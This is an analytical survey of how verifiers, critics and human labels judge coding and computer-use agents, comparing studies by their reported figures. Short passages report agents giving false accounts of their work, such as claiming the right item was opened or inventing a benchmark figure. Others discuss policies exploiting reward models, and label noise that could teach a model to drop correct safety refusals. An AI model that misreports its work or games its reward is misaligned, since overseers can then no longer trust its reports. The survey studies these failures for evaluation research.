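An agent can also write a test for its own patch, but if it has misunderstood the issue, the test may contain the same misunderstanding. As a first precaution, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, ran the agent's test on the patched code and again with the patch removed. A test that passes both times doesn't detect the bug, so the patch gets no credit for passing it. A search procedure using this check solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for a baseline that sampled eight attempts and used about twice as many steps.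 Without the second run, the procedure solved 47.4%.

A test can fail on the old code and still accept many wrong repairs. Suppose an agent changes a calendar library so that it accepts 29 February in leap years. A test that enters 29 February 2024 fails before the change and passes after it, but it would also pass if the library accepted 29 February in every year. Checking that the library rejects 29 February 2023 catches that mistake. Both tests would still pass if the library treated every year divisible by four as a leap year. Catching that error requires a date such as 29 February 2100, which the library should reject because 2100 is not a leap year.

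Mohsin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model to write such checks through reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

1. The model makes six attempts at an issue, each consisting of a patch and a test.
2. Fixed rules and another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, produce altered versions of the patch, for example with a shifted boundary or a wrong value.
3. The benchmark's own tests decide which of the altered versions and which of the other five patches are wrong.
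4. The model's test runs on the wrong ones. It catches a wrong repair only if one of its checks fails. A crash doesn't count, since a test could crash on a faulty program without checking anything.

Apart from two small terms for where the model edits and whether it reproduces the bug first, the reward for an attempt is

reward = 3C + (wrong repairs caught ÷ wrong repairs tried) + B + H

C is 1 if the model's patch passes the benchmark's tests and 0 otherwise. B is a bonus of 0.5 if the model's test catches every wrong repair. H is −0.5 if the test accepts the model's patch when it is wrong, −0.25 if it rejects the patch when it is correct, and 0 otherwise. If the patch is correct and the test accepts it and catches six of eight wrong repairs, the reward is 3.75. Catching all eight raises the reward to 4.5. The weight of 3 ensures that a correct patch always receives a higher reward than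 a wrong one, regardless of how good the test is.

When training favours a successful attempt, it gives extra weight to the checks that caught wrong repairs. If several checks catch the same wrong repair, the credit is divided among them, so a check gets the most credit for catching one that the others miss. After training, the median test contained 11 checks, up from none, and was nine lines shorter.

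### Right and wrong repairs

The researchers compared the model's tests at different stages of training on one fixed collection of repairs. The repairs came from issues outside the training set, although the researchers had used those issues earlier when developing the method.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong repairs rejected | Correct repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 68.0% |
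| Fine-tuned on agents' trajectories | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct patches | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the full reward | 87.4% | 80.0% |

The trained model accepted more correct repairs as well as rejecting more wrong ones, so it hadn't just become stricter. It still rejected one correct repair in five. In a separate experiment, the researchers reduced a check's credit when it failed on a correct alternative. The model then accepted 84.0% of such alternatives, up from 78.0%, and rejected slightly more wrong repairs.

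The 87.4% probably overstates how well the tests would work in practice. The tests rejected 91.0% of wrong repairs made by the rules used in training, but only 74.0% of natural mistakes by independent systems. The 74.0% is the safer guide, though it isn't clear why it is 13 points below the 87.4%, since Mohsin and colleagues describe the collection behind that figure as natural mistakes too.

Precision was only 41.7%, mostly because the collection contained few correct repairs. The acceptance rates imply that only about one repair in ten was correct.

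One experiment separated the effect of better tests from that of better patches by combining the original model's patches with the trained model's tests. The success rate on the 270 issues outside the training set rose from 31.9% to 36.5%, a gain of about 12 issues. It was 43.0% when the trained model wrote both the patches and the tests.

This method runs the tests it writes, so every repository needs a container, but the trained model needs no existing test for the bug. During training, however, the benchmark's tests determine which repairs count as wrong. If those tests are too weak, a wrong repair that passes is left out of the set the model should catch. If that repair is the model's own patch, the model receives the full reward for correctness, and its test loses 0.25 for rejecting the patch. If the tests are too strict, a correct repair enters the set and the model is rewarded for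 rejecting it. The 230 training issues came from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests have both faults.

The model may not learn all of these errors, because it never sees the benchmark's tests. To reject a patch that lacks `get_annotation`, it would have to guess that name. It could more easily learn to overlook certain kinds of mistakes. The evaluation wouldn't reveal this, because the same benchmark's tests determine which repairs in the collection count as correct.

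### Scoring an action before the agent takes it

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on a stronger model's preferences instead of test results. They took 500 successful trajectories by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sampled alternative actions at each step and ran them to see what happened. GPT-5.6 then scored the alternatives. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 30,000 of these scores to rate an action before the agent takes it. If the rating is low, the agent proposes other actions and takes the highest-rated one.

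With this verifier, MiniMax-M2.7's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the original cost, excluding the cost of running the small verifier. The system compared alternatives at only 3.4% of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data, improved from 72.6% to 74.3%.

Training contributed little to the success rate. Without it, the same small model already brought MiniMax-M2.7 to 76.9%, and results varied by about a point between runs. Training mainly made the verifier more selective, since the untrained model called for alternatives at 12.6% of steps and raised the cost to 1.20 times the original.

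Test results affect the training data only through the choice of successful trajectories. GPT-5.6 assigns the scores, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may inherit GPT-5.6's biases. For example, if GPT-5.6 scores a cautious extra search above a correct edit, the verifier will learn to do the same, with no test result to correct it.

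## The OpenHands critic, which learns from merged and surviving code

A developer who uses a coding agent at work seldom has a hidden test for the result, but still has to decide whether to merge the code, rewrite parts of it or throw it away. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used these decisions as success labels. They trained a verifier, which they call a critic, on sessions in which people used the OpenHands agent program for their own work.

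An earlier critic for the same program had learned from unit tests. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict a score for every action. The last action's target score was 1 if the patch passed the tests and 0 if it failed. Each earlier action's target was 0.99 times the next action's, so an action 50 steps before the end of a successful attempt had a target of 0.61. Using this critic to choose among five attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%. Wang believed that with enough data, such a critic could also be useful in everyday programming. But OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reported that critics trained only on benchmark attempts did poorly on real sessions.

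### Segments, merges and surviving lines

A benchmark attempt starts with one request and ends with one patch, but in a real session the user reads the result, asks for changes and sometimes drops the original plan. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each conversation into segments, each of which begins with a user message and ends when the agent declares the work finished. Their data contain 38,241 conversations with 151,837 segments, or about four per conversation.

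A segment can have two labels. The merge label is 1 if the project accepted the pull request the segment contributed to, and 0 otherwise. All segments linked to a pull request get the same merge label, even if the user later discarded one segment's work.

Code survival measures each segment's own contribution. A pull request consists of commits, which are recorded sets of changes, and the researchers trace each commit to the segment that produced it. Then

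survival = lines from the segment's commits that are in the merged change ÷ all lines in the segment's commits

where only added and modified lines count. Suppose a user asks the agent to make a calendar library accept 29 February, then to shorten an error message, and then to explain the new function. The first request leads to two commits, of 40 and 20 lines. The user rewrites 15 of these lines before merging the pull request.

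| Segment | Lines committed | Lines in the merged change | Survival | Merge label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 29 February | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Shorten the error message | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Explain the function | 0 | 0 | No label | 1 |

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training the critic on the survival score. The first counts a segment as a success only if every line survived, so a score of 0.75 is a failure. The second requires at least half the lines to survive, so 0.75 is a success. The third trains the critic to predict the score itself, in this case 0.75.

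A program decides whether a line survived by looking for the same text in the same file of the merged change. If the user moves the code to another file, every line counts as lost, even if the work was good. A user may also delete correct code because the plan has changed.

Lines can also survive because nobody looked at them closely. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to log them publicly. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote practically all the committed code, and 55.9% when they contributed code too. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher figure may reflect less scrutiny. In an automatic scan, code written almost entirely by the agent introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as jointly written code.

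Tracking code after the merge doesn't produce a clear label either. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from merged pull requests. When each pull request had equal weight, developers changed ag2ents' lines at a rate 17% lower than human-written lines, but the result depended on the agent, the merge date and the calculation method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined agents separately and found a statistically significant difference only for GitHub Copilot.

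Merge decisions are also noisy. In a METR study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

Most segments have neither label. Of all segments, 5,349 (4%) have a survival label and 9,750 (6%) have a merge label. Many segments produce no commit, and the researchers gave no survival label when they couldn't tell which segment a commit came from. After they set aside a test set, 4,266 of the 150,290 training segments had a survival label, which is less than 3%.

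### Twenty-four features for the unlabelled segments

To learn from the other segments, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to describe each one with a rubric of 24 features. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests, misunderstanding the request or repeating the same failed action three times. Nine concern the user's next message, such as whether the user corrects the agent, expresses frustration or asks for the work to be undone. The last two record technical failures, such as a network fault. The input to o3 includes the user's next message but not whether the code was merged or survived.

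The critic is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one output for success and others for the features. It learns to predict the features on every segment, and success only on segments with an outcome label. The outputs share the rest of the network, so what the model learns about skipped tests from 150,000 segments can help it learn to predict success from a few thousand. The critic scores a segment as soon as the agent finishes, so it has to predict how the user will react.

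This works best if the features are related to success. The table shows how much the success rate changes, in percentage points, when a feature is present.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished or non-working code | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Too little testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Misunderstood request | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Repeated failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
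| Unrequested additions | −2 | −5 | +4 |
| User asks to remove or undo work | – | – | −13 |

Faults that strongly predict failure on the benchmarks barely predict it in real sessions, and some are associated with slightly more success. One possible reason is that agents get stuck more often on long coding tasks, and users keep more of the code from those tasks. The feature most strongly linked to real outcomes is a request to undo the work, which is close to being the outcome itself.

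The trained critic reproduces o3's feature labels with an average AUC of 0.78, though this doesn't show whether o3's labels were correct. The critic takes about 1 second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

### Predicting real outcomes

The test set contains 1,547 real segments from 386 conversations. All have a merge label and 1,083 have a survival label. Wang and colleagues also had their critics choose among eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The choice matters only on the 148 of 500 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

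| What the critic learned from | AUC on real outcomes | Success when choosing among eight attempts, 148 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merges | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival of every line, and features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival of at least half the lines, and features | 0.54 | 72.1% |
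| Survival as a number, and features | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The best critic reached an AUC of 0.69. It accepted 87% of the successful segments with a precision of 60%. About 54% of the test segments counted as successes, so it must also have accepted about two-thirds of the failures.

Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is a better training signal than merges, citing AUCs of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merges. OpenHands gives only these two figures in its summary. Without the features, however, the AUCs are 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merges. On a test set of this size, sampling error could change an AUC by about 0.03 in either direction, and by more if segments from the same conversation tend to have the same outcome. Adding the features improved the AUC for only one of the three ways of using survival, and lowered it for merges.

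The two AUCs also measure different things, because the researchers tested each critic on the outcome it was trained to predict, either merging or survival. Survival may be easier to predict, since a merge also depends on information the critic doesn't have, such as whether a reviewer had time. A fairer comparison would test both critics on both outcomes.

The poor result for the benchmark-only critic is also hard to interpret. It learned from 4,238 SWE-Gym attempts, which is in the range where Shum and colleagues found that having more attempts to choose from can make selection worse. Its success rate on the 148 tasks fell from 49.2% when it chose between two attempts to 45.6% when it chose among eight. It failed at selection even on a benchmark much like the one it was trained on, so the difference between benchmarks and real work can't be the only problem.

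The critics trained on real outcomes also learned from the same SWE-Gym attempts. Adding the survival labels gave them about 8,500 labelled examples, and adding the merge labels gave them about 12,400, so both the kind and the amount of data differ in the comparison. More labels aren't enough by themselves, since the critic trained on merges without features did no better than random selection. But the experiment can't show how a verifier trained on 100,000 benchmark attempts, such as SWE-RM, would do on real sessions.

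### Choosing between two models' attempts

The best critic raised success on the 148 tasks from 57.9% to 73.8%, which raised success over all 500 tasks from 73.2% to 77.8%. A perfect verifier would have reached about 86% over all 500. The gain was much smaller when the critic chose among attempts by only one of the two models. The table shows the gain over random choice in percentage points.

| What the critic learned from | Four attempts by Sonnet 4.5 | Four attempts by Opus 4.5 | Eight attempts by both |
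|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival of every line, and features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival of at least half the lines, and features | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |

Wang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the features make a critic more reliable across models, because the critic trained on survival alone did worse than random choice on Opus's attempts. The best critic beat random choice for both models, but by only a few tasks each.

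The gain in the last column may be larger because the critics can tell the two models' attempts apart and prefer one model. The number of attempts doesn't explain it, since the best critic already gained 14.8 points when it chose among four attempts from the combined set. If one model solved 10 percentage points more of the 500 tasks than the other, always choosing its attempts would beat random choice by 5 points without any judgement of the code. The best critic gained slightly less than that over all 500 tasks. A preference for the weaker model could explain why the benchmark-only critic lost 12.3 points.

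Another possible reason is that one model's four attempts at a task often all succeed or all fail, so choosing among them helps less. Comparing the critic with a rule that always picks the stronger model would show how much the critic adds. Until then, the gains of 2.6 and 3.9 points are a better guide for a developer who uses a single model.

### Early stopping and training data

A system can also use the critic to decide when to stop making attempts. In the early-stopping test, the system made up to eight attempts and accepted the first that scored above 0.5. With the best critic, it needed 1.35 attempts on average and did 17.7 points better than random choice on the 148 tasks. Wang and colleagues report an 83% saving in computation compared with always making eight attempts. Compared with making a single attempt, the system used 35% more computation.

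The benchmark-only critic gained 12.9 points in the same test, using 5.12 attempts on average, even though it did worse than random selection when choosing among two, four or eight attempts. The gains from early stopping are therefore weak evidence that a critic judges attempts well.

In the product, a low score can instead keep the agent working on the same task. Under an optional setting described in OpenHands' *Critic* documentation, the agent continues until its score reaches 0.6 or it has tried three more times. OpenHands labels the critic experimental.

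Wang and colleagues also used the critic to select training data. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model on three sets of 3,673 real segments each and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training segments | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 46.6% |
| Chosen at random | 231 | 46.2% |
| Highest scores from the critic | 239 | 47.8% |
| All lines survived | 252 | 50.4% |

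The model trained on the critic's selection solved only six more tasks than the original model, which could easily be chance. Selecting segments by their actual survival labels worked better, but this may be partly because it provided more coding examples. A segment has a survival label only if the agent committed code, so this filter also removes segments in which the agent only answered a question.

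### Training directly on users' replies

Users often comment on the agent's work well before they merge any code. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. Wang and colleagues train their critic to predict such replies. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues against training a reward model on them. Users' preferences are varied and often unstated, so a reward model can only learn a simplified version of them. As the policy improves, it learns to exploit the difference between this version and the real preferences. The Qwen team therefore trained the policy directly on labels derived from the replies.

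The data contain 125,528 trajectories from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The trajectories contain 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's response. A Qwen model labelled each user message as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's previous response. It had to quote words from the message as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt.

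Excluding opening messages, which have no previous response to judge, 76.6% of user messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Users seldom praise good work and usually just make the next request. Still, 23.5% of the messages expressed a judgment, while only 4% of the OpenHands segments had a survival label. Of the negative messages, 56.6% were about errors in carrying out the task, such as a style change that had no effect, and 21.1% were about a misunderstanding. Others objected to unrequested changes, as in "Revert to the previous colors".

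The model also judged 98.9% of the users' evaluations to be reasonable. In conversations it classed as failures, 60.8% of rounds were negative, compared with 7.6% in those it classed as successes. The Qwen team treats this as a cross-check, but the same model made both judgements, so a consistent misreading of users would affect both.

### Learning from approval and objection

The simplest method, which the Qwen team used as the baseline, trains the policy to imitate every response regardless of the user's reaction. A second method gives a response a weight of 1.2 if the user approved of it, 1.0 if the reaction was neutral and 0.8 if the user rejected it. The policy is therefore still trained to imitate rejected responses, but less strongly.

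The third method, Span-KTO, makes rejected responses less likely. Direct Preference Optimization needs a better and a worse action to compare, and the conversations contained only 9,253 usable pairs. Span-KTO can learn from a single response with a positive or negative label. It first measures how much training has changed the probability of the whole response:

r = Σ (log π(token) − log π₀(token))

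Here π is the probability that the policy now gives each token, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training, and the sum runs over all tokens in the response. Let z be a running average of r over recent responses, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). The loss is

- −σ(β(r − z)) if the user approved
- −σ(−β(r − z)) if the user objected

where β was 0.01 in the best version. Suppose r is 60 and z is 10, so β(r − z) is 0.5. If the user approved, the loss is −0.62, and raising r lowers it further. If the user objected, the loss is −0.38, and training lowers it by reducing r. The push gets weaker as a response moves away from the average. At a difference of 400 instead of 50, it is about a thirteenth as strong, which limits how far training will go on any one label. The policy simply imitates responses that drew a neutral reply.

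| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Average of three SWE-bench versions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate every response equally | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Weight responses by the user's reaction | 55.2% | 44.4% |
| Span-KTO | 59.8% | 47.8% |

Span-KTO also did best on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, with a success rate of 28.1% compared with 14.8% for plain imitation. On OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow instructions about their working environment, it scored 67.4%, barely above the weighting method's 67.0%. On unsolved tasks, a model acting as a judge rated Span-KTO's trajectories 34.5% better for efficiency and 26.5% better for communication than the baseline's.

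Rejected responses were useful training data. When the Qwen team gave them a weight of zero in the second method, the three-benchmark average fell to 37.2%, below that of plain imitation. A weight of 0.5 gave 35.1%. A long response that a user rejects may still contain many sensible searches and edits, which are lost if the response is removed. But the results show no clear pattern as the weight changes, so some of the differences may be noise.

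Span-KTO's advantage also depends on its settings. With β at 0.02 instead of 0.01, its average was 43.8%, slightly below the weighting method's. The Qwen team compared these settings on the same three benchmarks it used to report the results, and chose the best checkpoint of each method, so the published gain is probably somewhat too high.

### Whether a reward model loses too much

The Qwen team's experiments don't test its objection to reward models, because none of the three methods uses a reward model trained on the same replies. The chosen method also simplifies what users want, since the labelling model reduces each message to positive, neutral or negative before training. Its advantage is that the labels apply to responses users saw, so the policy can't earn a reward by producing a new kind of response that a learned verifier misjudges. It can still learn from wrong labels.

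*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did train a reward model on users' replies, taken from ordinary conversations with chatbots. Feedback was similarly rare there, with about 82% of a sample of 10,000 replies neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. From a larger set, the researchers obtained 186,000 labelled responses, partly by counting relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of the RM-Bench test. The best competitor, with 20 billion parameters, scored 62.8%, and two 70-billion-parameter reward models scored 47.8% and 54.0%. On another test, RewardBench, their model scored 86.0%, below the best competitor's 95.1%. For the same amount of data, replies from more users produced a better reward model.

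This is some evidence that a reward model can learn useful preferences from replies. Peng and colleagues also used theirs to train a policy, which improved at mathematics, following instructions and creative writing. But most chatbot conversations are much simpler to judge than a long software session, and the policy might still learn to exploit the reward model with more training.

Peng and colleagues also found that a few consistent errors can do a lot of damage. Users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request, and the complaints became negative labels. The researchers corrected about 572 such labels, roughly 0.3% of the total. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the correction, its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The Qwen team's labelling model flagged about 0.8% of the negative messages in that team's own data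 as unfair to the assistant. If those complaints concern the same kind of correct behaviour, such as refusing to skip a safety check, a policy trained on them could learn to avoid that behaviour.

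## Computer-use verifiers and human judgements of success

A coding agent leaves a patch, which a program can test and a user can merge or reject. A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, and often the only evidence of its work is a recording of the session. Researchers have paid people to label such recordings and have used the labels to test automatic verifiers. Most of these verifiers are prompted judges, but a few are trained on labels from other models or from programmed checks.

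### Why a recorded session is hard to judge

Recordings of computer-use agents are long, and a single screenshot can decide the verdict. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected trajectories of up to 100 steps, with a screenshot, an action and the agent's reasoning for each step. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent set the right filters but chose a car that cost more than another one visible in the results.

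Some evidence of success never appears on the screen. A screenshot of a text editor doesn't show what the saved file contains. If a user asked for notes on every slide of a presentation, the recording may show only the slides that the agent opened.

Requests can also be ambiguous. An agent may book the right table through OpenTable when the user named Resy, another booking service. Rosset and colleagues judge such cases by the user's main purpose, so they would normally accept the booking. They also forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, but not one that adds an unrequested warranty to a purchase.

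An agent can do everything right and still fail because the site requires a login, shows a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block programs) or has sold out of the product.

### Strict rules and lenient judges

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared programmed rules and prompted judges with human experts. It used 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models, collected as the agents attempted 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts recorded whether each attempt succeeded, whether it had side effects and whether the agent repeated itself pointlessly. A second expert also labelled one group of trajectories and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

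The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the attempts that the experts accepted. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the answer because it contained more than the park's name.

The 12 prompted judges made the opposite mistake of accepting failed attempts. The most precise of them, which used GPT-4o, found 83.1% of the successes, but 30% of the attempts it accepted had failed. The table shows how this affects the measured success rates of the four agents on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites.

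| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under both the rules and the judge. The rules therefore did more than set a higher standard, which would have lowered every score without changing the agents' order.

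Many of the judges' mistakes came from trusting the agent. In one task, the agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

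A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot and 62.1% when it also received the accessibility tree, a text description of the page's elements, so the extra information didn't help. Only about 7% of the same judge's warnings about side effects were correct.

The experts' labels are open to dispute too. Rosset and colleagues, using their own guidelines, had an expert re-examine 30 attempts that the benchmark records as successes, and 8 of them had failed. In one of these, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot.

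### Criteria written before anyone sees the attempt

Rosset and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a prompted judge called the Universal Verifier. It uses GPT-5.2, about 2,000 lines of prompts and 3,000 lines of code. Its criteria are specific to each task, like the rubrics that Raghavendra and colleagues used for software patches, and the model writes them from the request alone. In early versions, the model wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in a single call, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.

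Most of the work on the rubrics went into removing unfair criteria. One user asked for a music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and for songs on Spotify by any of the artists. An early rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent's attempt earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. Under the improved rubric, it earned 5 out of 6 and passed.

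Two other rules prevent the verifier from penalising an agent twice or for something impossible:

- It judges each criterion separately. An agent had to find the member of two boy bands with the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.
- Some criteria apply only under a condition. If a user asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight, the criterion about the price counts only if such a flight exists.

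The verifier then uses a model to score every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, and keeps the highest-scoring few for each criterion. If the task is to find the best men's face wash according to a magazine and buy it on Amazon, screenshots of magazine articles go with the first criterion and screenshots of Amazon go with the later ones. In a typical case with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this left ten screenshots to examine closely. The whole procedure took 65 model calls, though most can run at the same time.

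The verifier scores the rubric twice, first using the agent's text and actions, then adding the screenshots, which take precedence. Differences between the two passes can expose invented claims. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8%. A separate step checks for side effects, because a rubric can't list everything that might go wrong. This step flagged an agent that was asked to compare delivery times for a car part and also added the part to the shopping cart.

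### A login wall, scored twice

The Universal Verifier returns two scores. The process score measures how well the agent worked under the circumstances:

process score = points earned ÷ points available, counting only the criteria that apply

The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user asks an agent to put a certain jacket in her shopping cart. The rubric gives 4 points for finding the jacket, 2 for choosing her size and 4 for adding it to the cart.

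| What happens | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds the right jacket | 10/10 | Success |
| The shop demands a login before the last step, and the agent reports this and stops | 10/10 | Failure |
| The agent adds a different jacket in the right size | 6/10 | Failure |

In the second case, the user has no jacket in her cart, but the agent had no password and could do nothing more. Training the agent on outcomes alone would discourage its correct behaviour at the login page, while training it on the process score alone would reward attempts that do not complete the user's task.

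The two scores often differ. When GPT-5 worked as an agent on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, 64.9% of its attempts passed the process threshold of 0.8, but only 48.6% passed on outcome. At least 16% of the attempts therefore passed on process but failed on outcome.

The process score depends on judging what the agent could control. Rosset and colleagues deduct points when an agent gives up after one failed try, so the verifier has to distinguish a real obstacle from a lack of effort. People also find this hard. When two annotators judged each trajectory, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.57 for outcomes and 0.45 for process.

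### Agreement before and after seeing the verdict

Rosset and colleagues released their human labels as CUAVerifierBench, which contains 246 trajectories by Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 of them. The table compares the outcome verdicts of three prompted judges with these labels. WebVoyager's judge reads screenshots and the final answer. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and reads the full list of actions.

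| Verifier | Model | Kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

Switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 mostly made them stricter, so the newer model doesn't explain the Universal Verifier's lead. On these trajectories, the Universal Verifier would be a good filter for training data because it lets through hardly any failures for an agent to imitate, though it also rejects a third of the successes.

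However, the researchers also used these 140 trajectories to develop the verifier. The first author made 32 versions over three weeks and measured each one's agreement with the labels. An AI agent that started without prompts reached a kappa of about 0.55 in a day, and it improved on the expert's prompts when it started from them. Kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical prompts.

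The other 106 trajectories are a better test. Two outside annotators labelled each of them, first without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and then after reading its verdict and reasons.

| Human labels | Kappa with the verifier | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verdict | 0.39 | 5% | 62% |
| After seeing the verdict | 0.63 | 4% | 35% |

The paper's main results use the second set of labels and give a kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. For labels given independently, kappa is 0.39 between the verifier and people, and 0.57 between people. Raw agreement is about 79% in both cases, but this is not very informative because most attempts failed. The error rates imply that people accepted about 30 of the 106 attempts, so a verifier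 that rejected everything would have agreed with them on 72%. The Universal Verifier accepted about 15, and people had independently accepted about 11 of those.

The annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts after reading the verifier's reasons, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected real oversights. One annotator had missed the cheaper Porsche, and had credited another agent with naming the services at a UPS location although no screenshot showed those services. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation. New annotators could judge the disputed attempts without knowing which verdict came from the verifier, to show how much of the change was deference.

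### Forty-seven minutes per label

In July 2026, Sun and colleagues published a larger set of human labels that covers websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Their annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks and kept about 800. Agents from four model families attempted them, and three computer-science graduate students independently labelled each of the 1,128 usable trajectories. Even a correct answer counted as a failure if the agent hadn't obtained or confirmed it on the computer.

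All three annotators agreed on 75% of the trajectories. Two senior reviewers discussed the other 282 and settled each verdict. They also discarded 109 trajectories with other problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. On average, two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. The paper also reports a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, of 0.797. Without calibration, 83.3% agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.66 if the annotators' verdicts split between success and failure as the final labels did. The reviewers later rechecked 373 of the more difficult trajectories and found 18 wrong labels.

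The labelling and reviews took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each trajectory in the final set. SWE-Gym needed about five minutes of human work per task to produce reusable tests, whereas a human label for a computer session applies only to that session. SWE-RM learned from about 100,000 labelled attempts. Labelling as many computer sessions at 47 minutes each would take some 78,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work for one person.

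### What fools the judges

Sun and colleagues tested 27 prompted judges, each given the last five screenshots and the text of the whole trajectory. They also made a harder test from 284 of the trajectories, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. In the table, "caught" is the share of failed attempts that the judge rejected.

| Judge | Type | Accuracy, all | Caught, all | Accuracy, hard | Caught, hard |
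|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompted | 89.7% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted | 89.5% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 81.0% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Prompted | 69.4% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Prompted | 76.7% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | Trained | 86.1% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | Trained | 85.6% | 86.2% | 62.7% | 60.1% |

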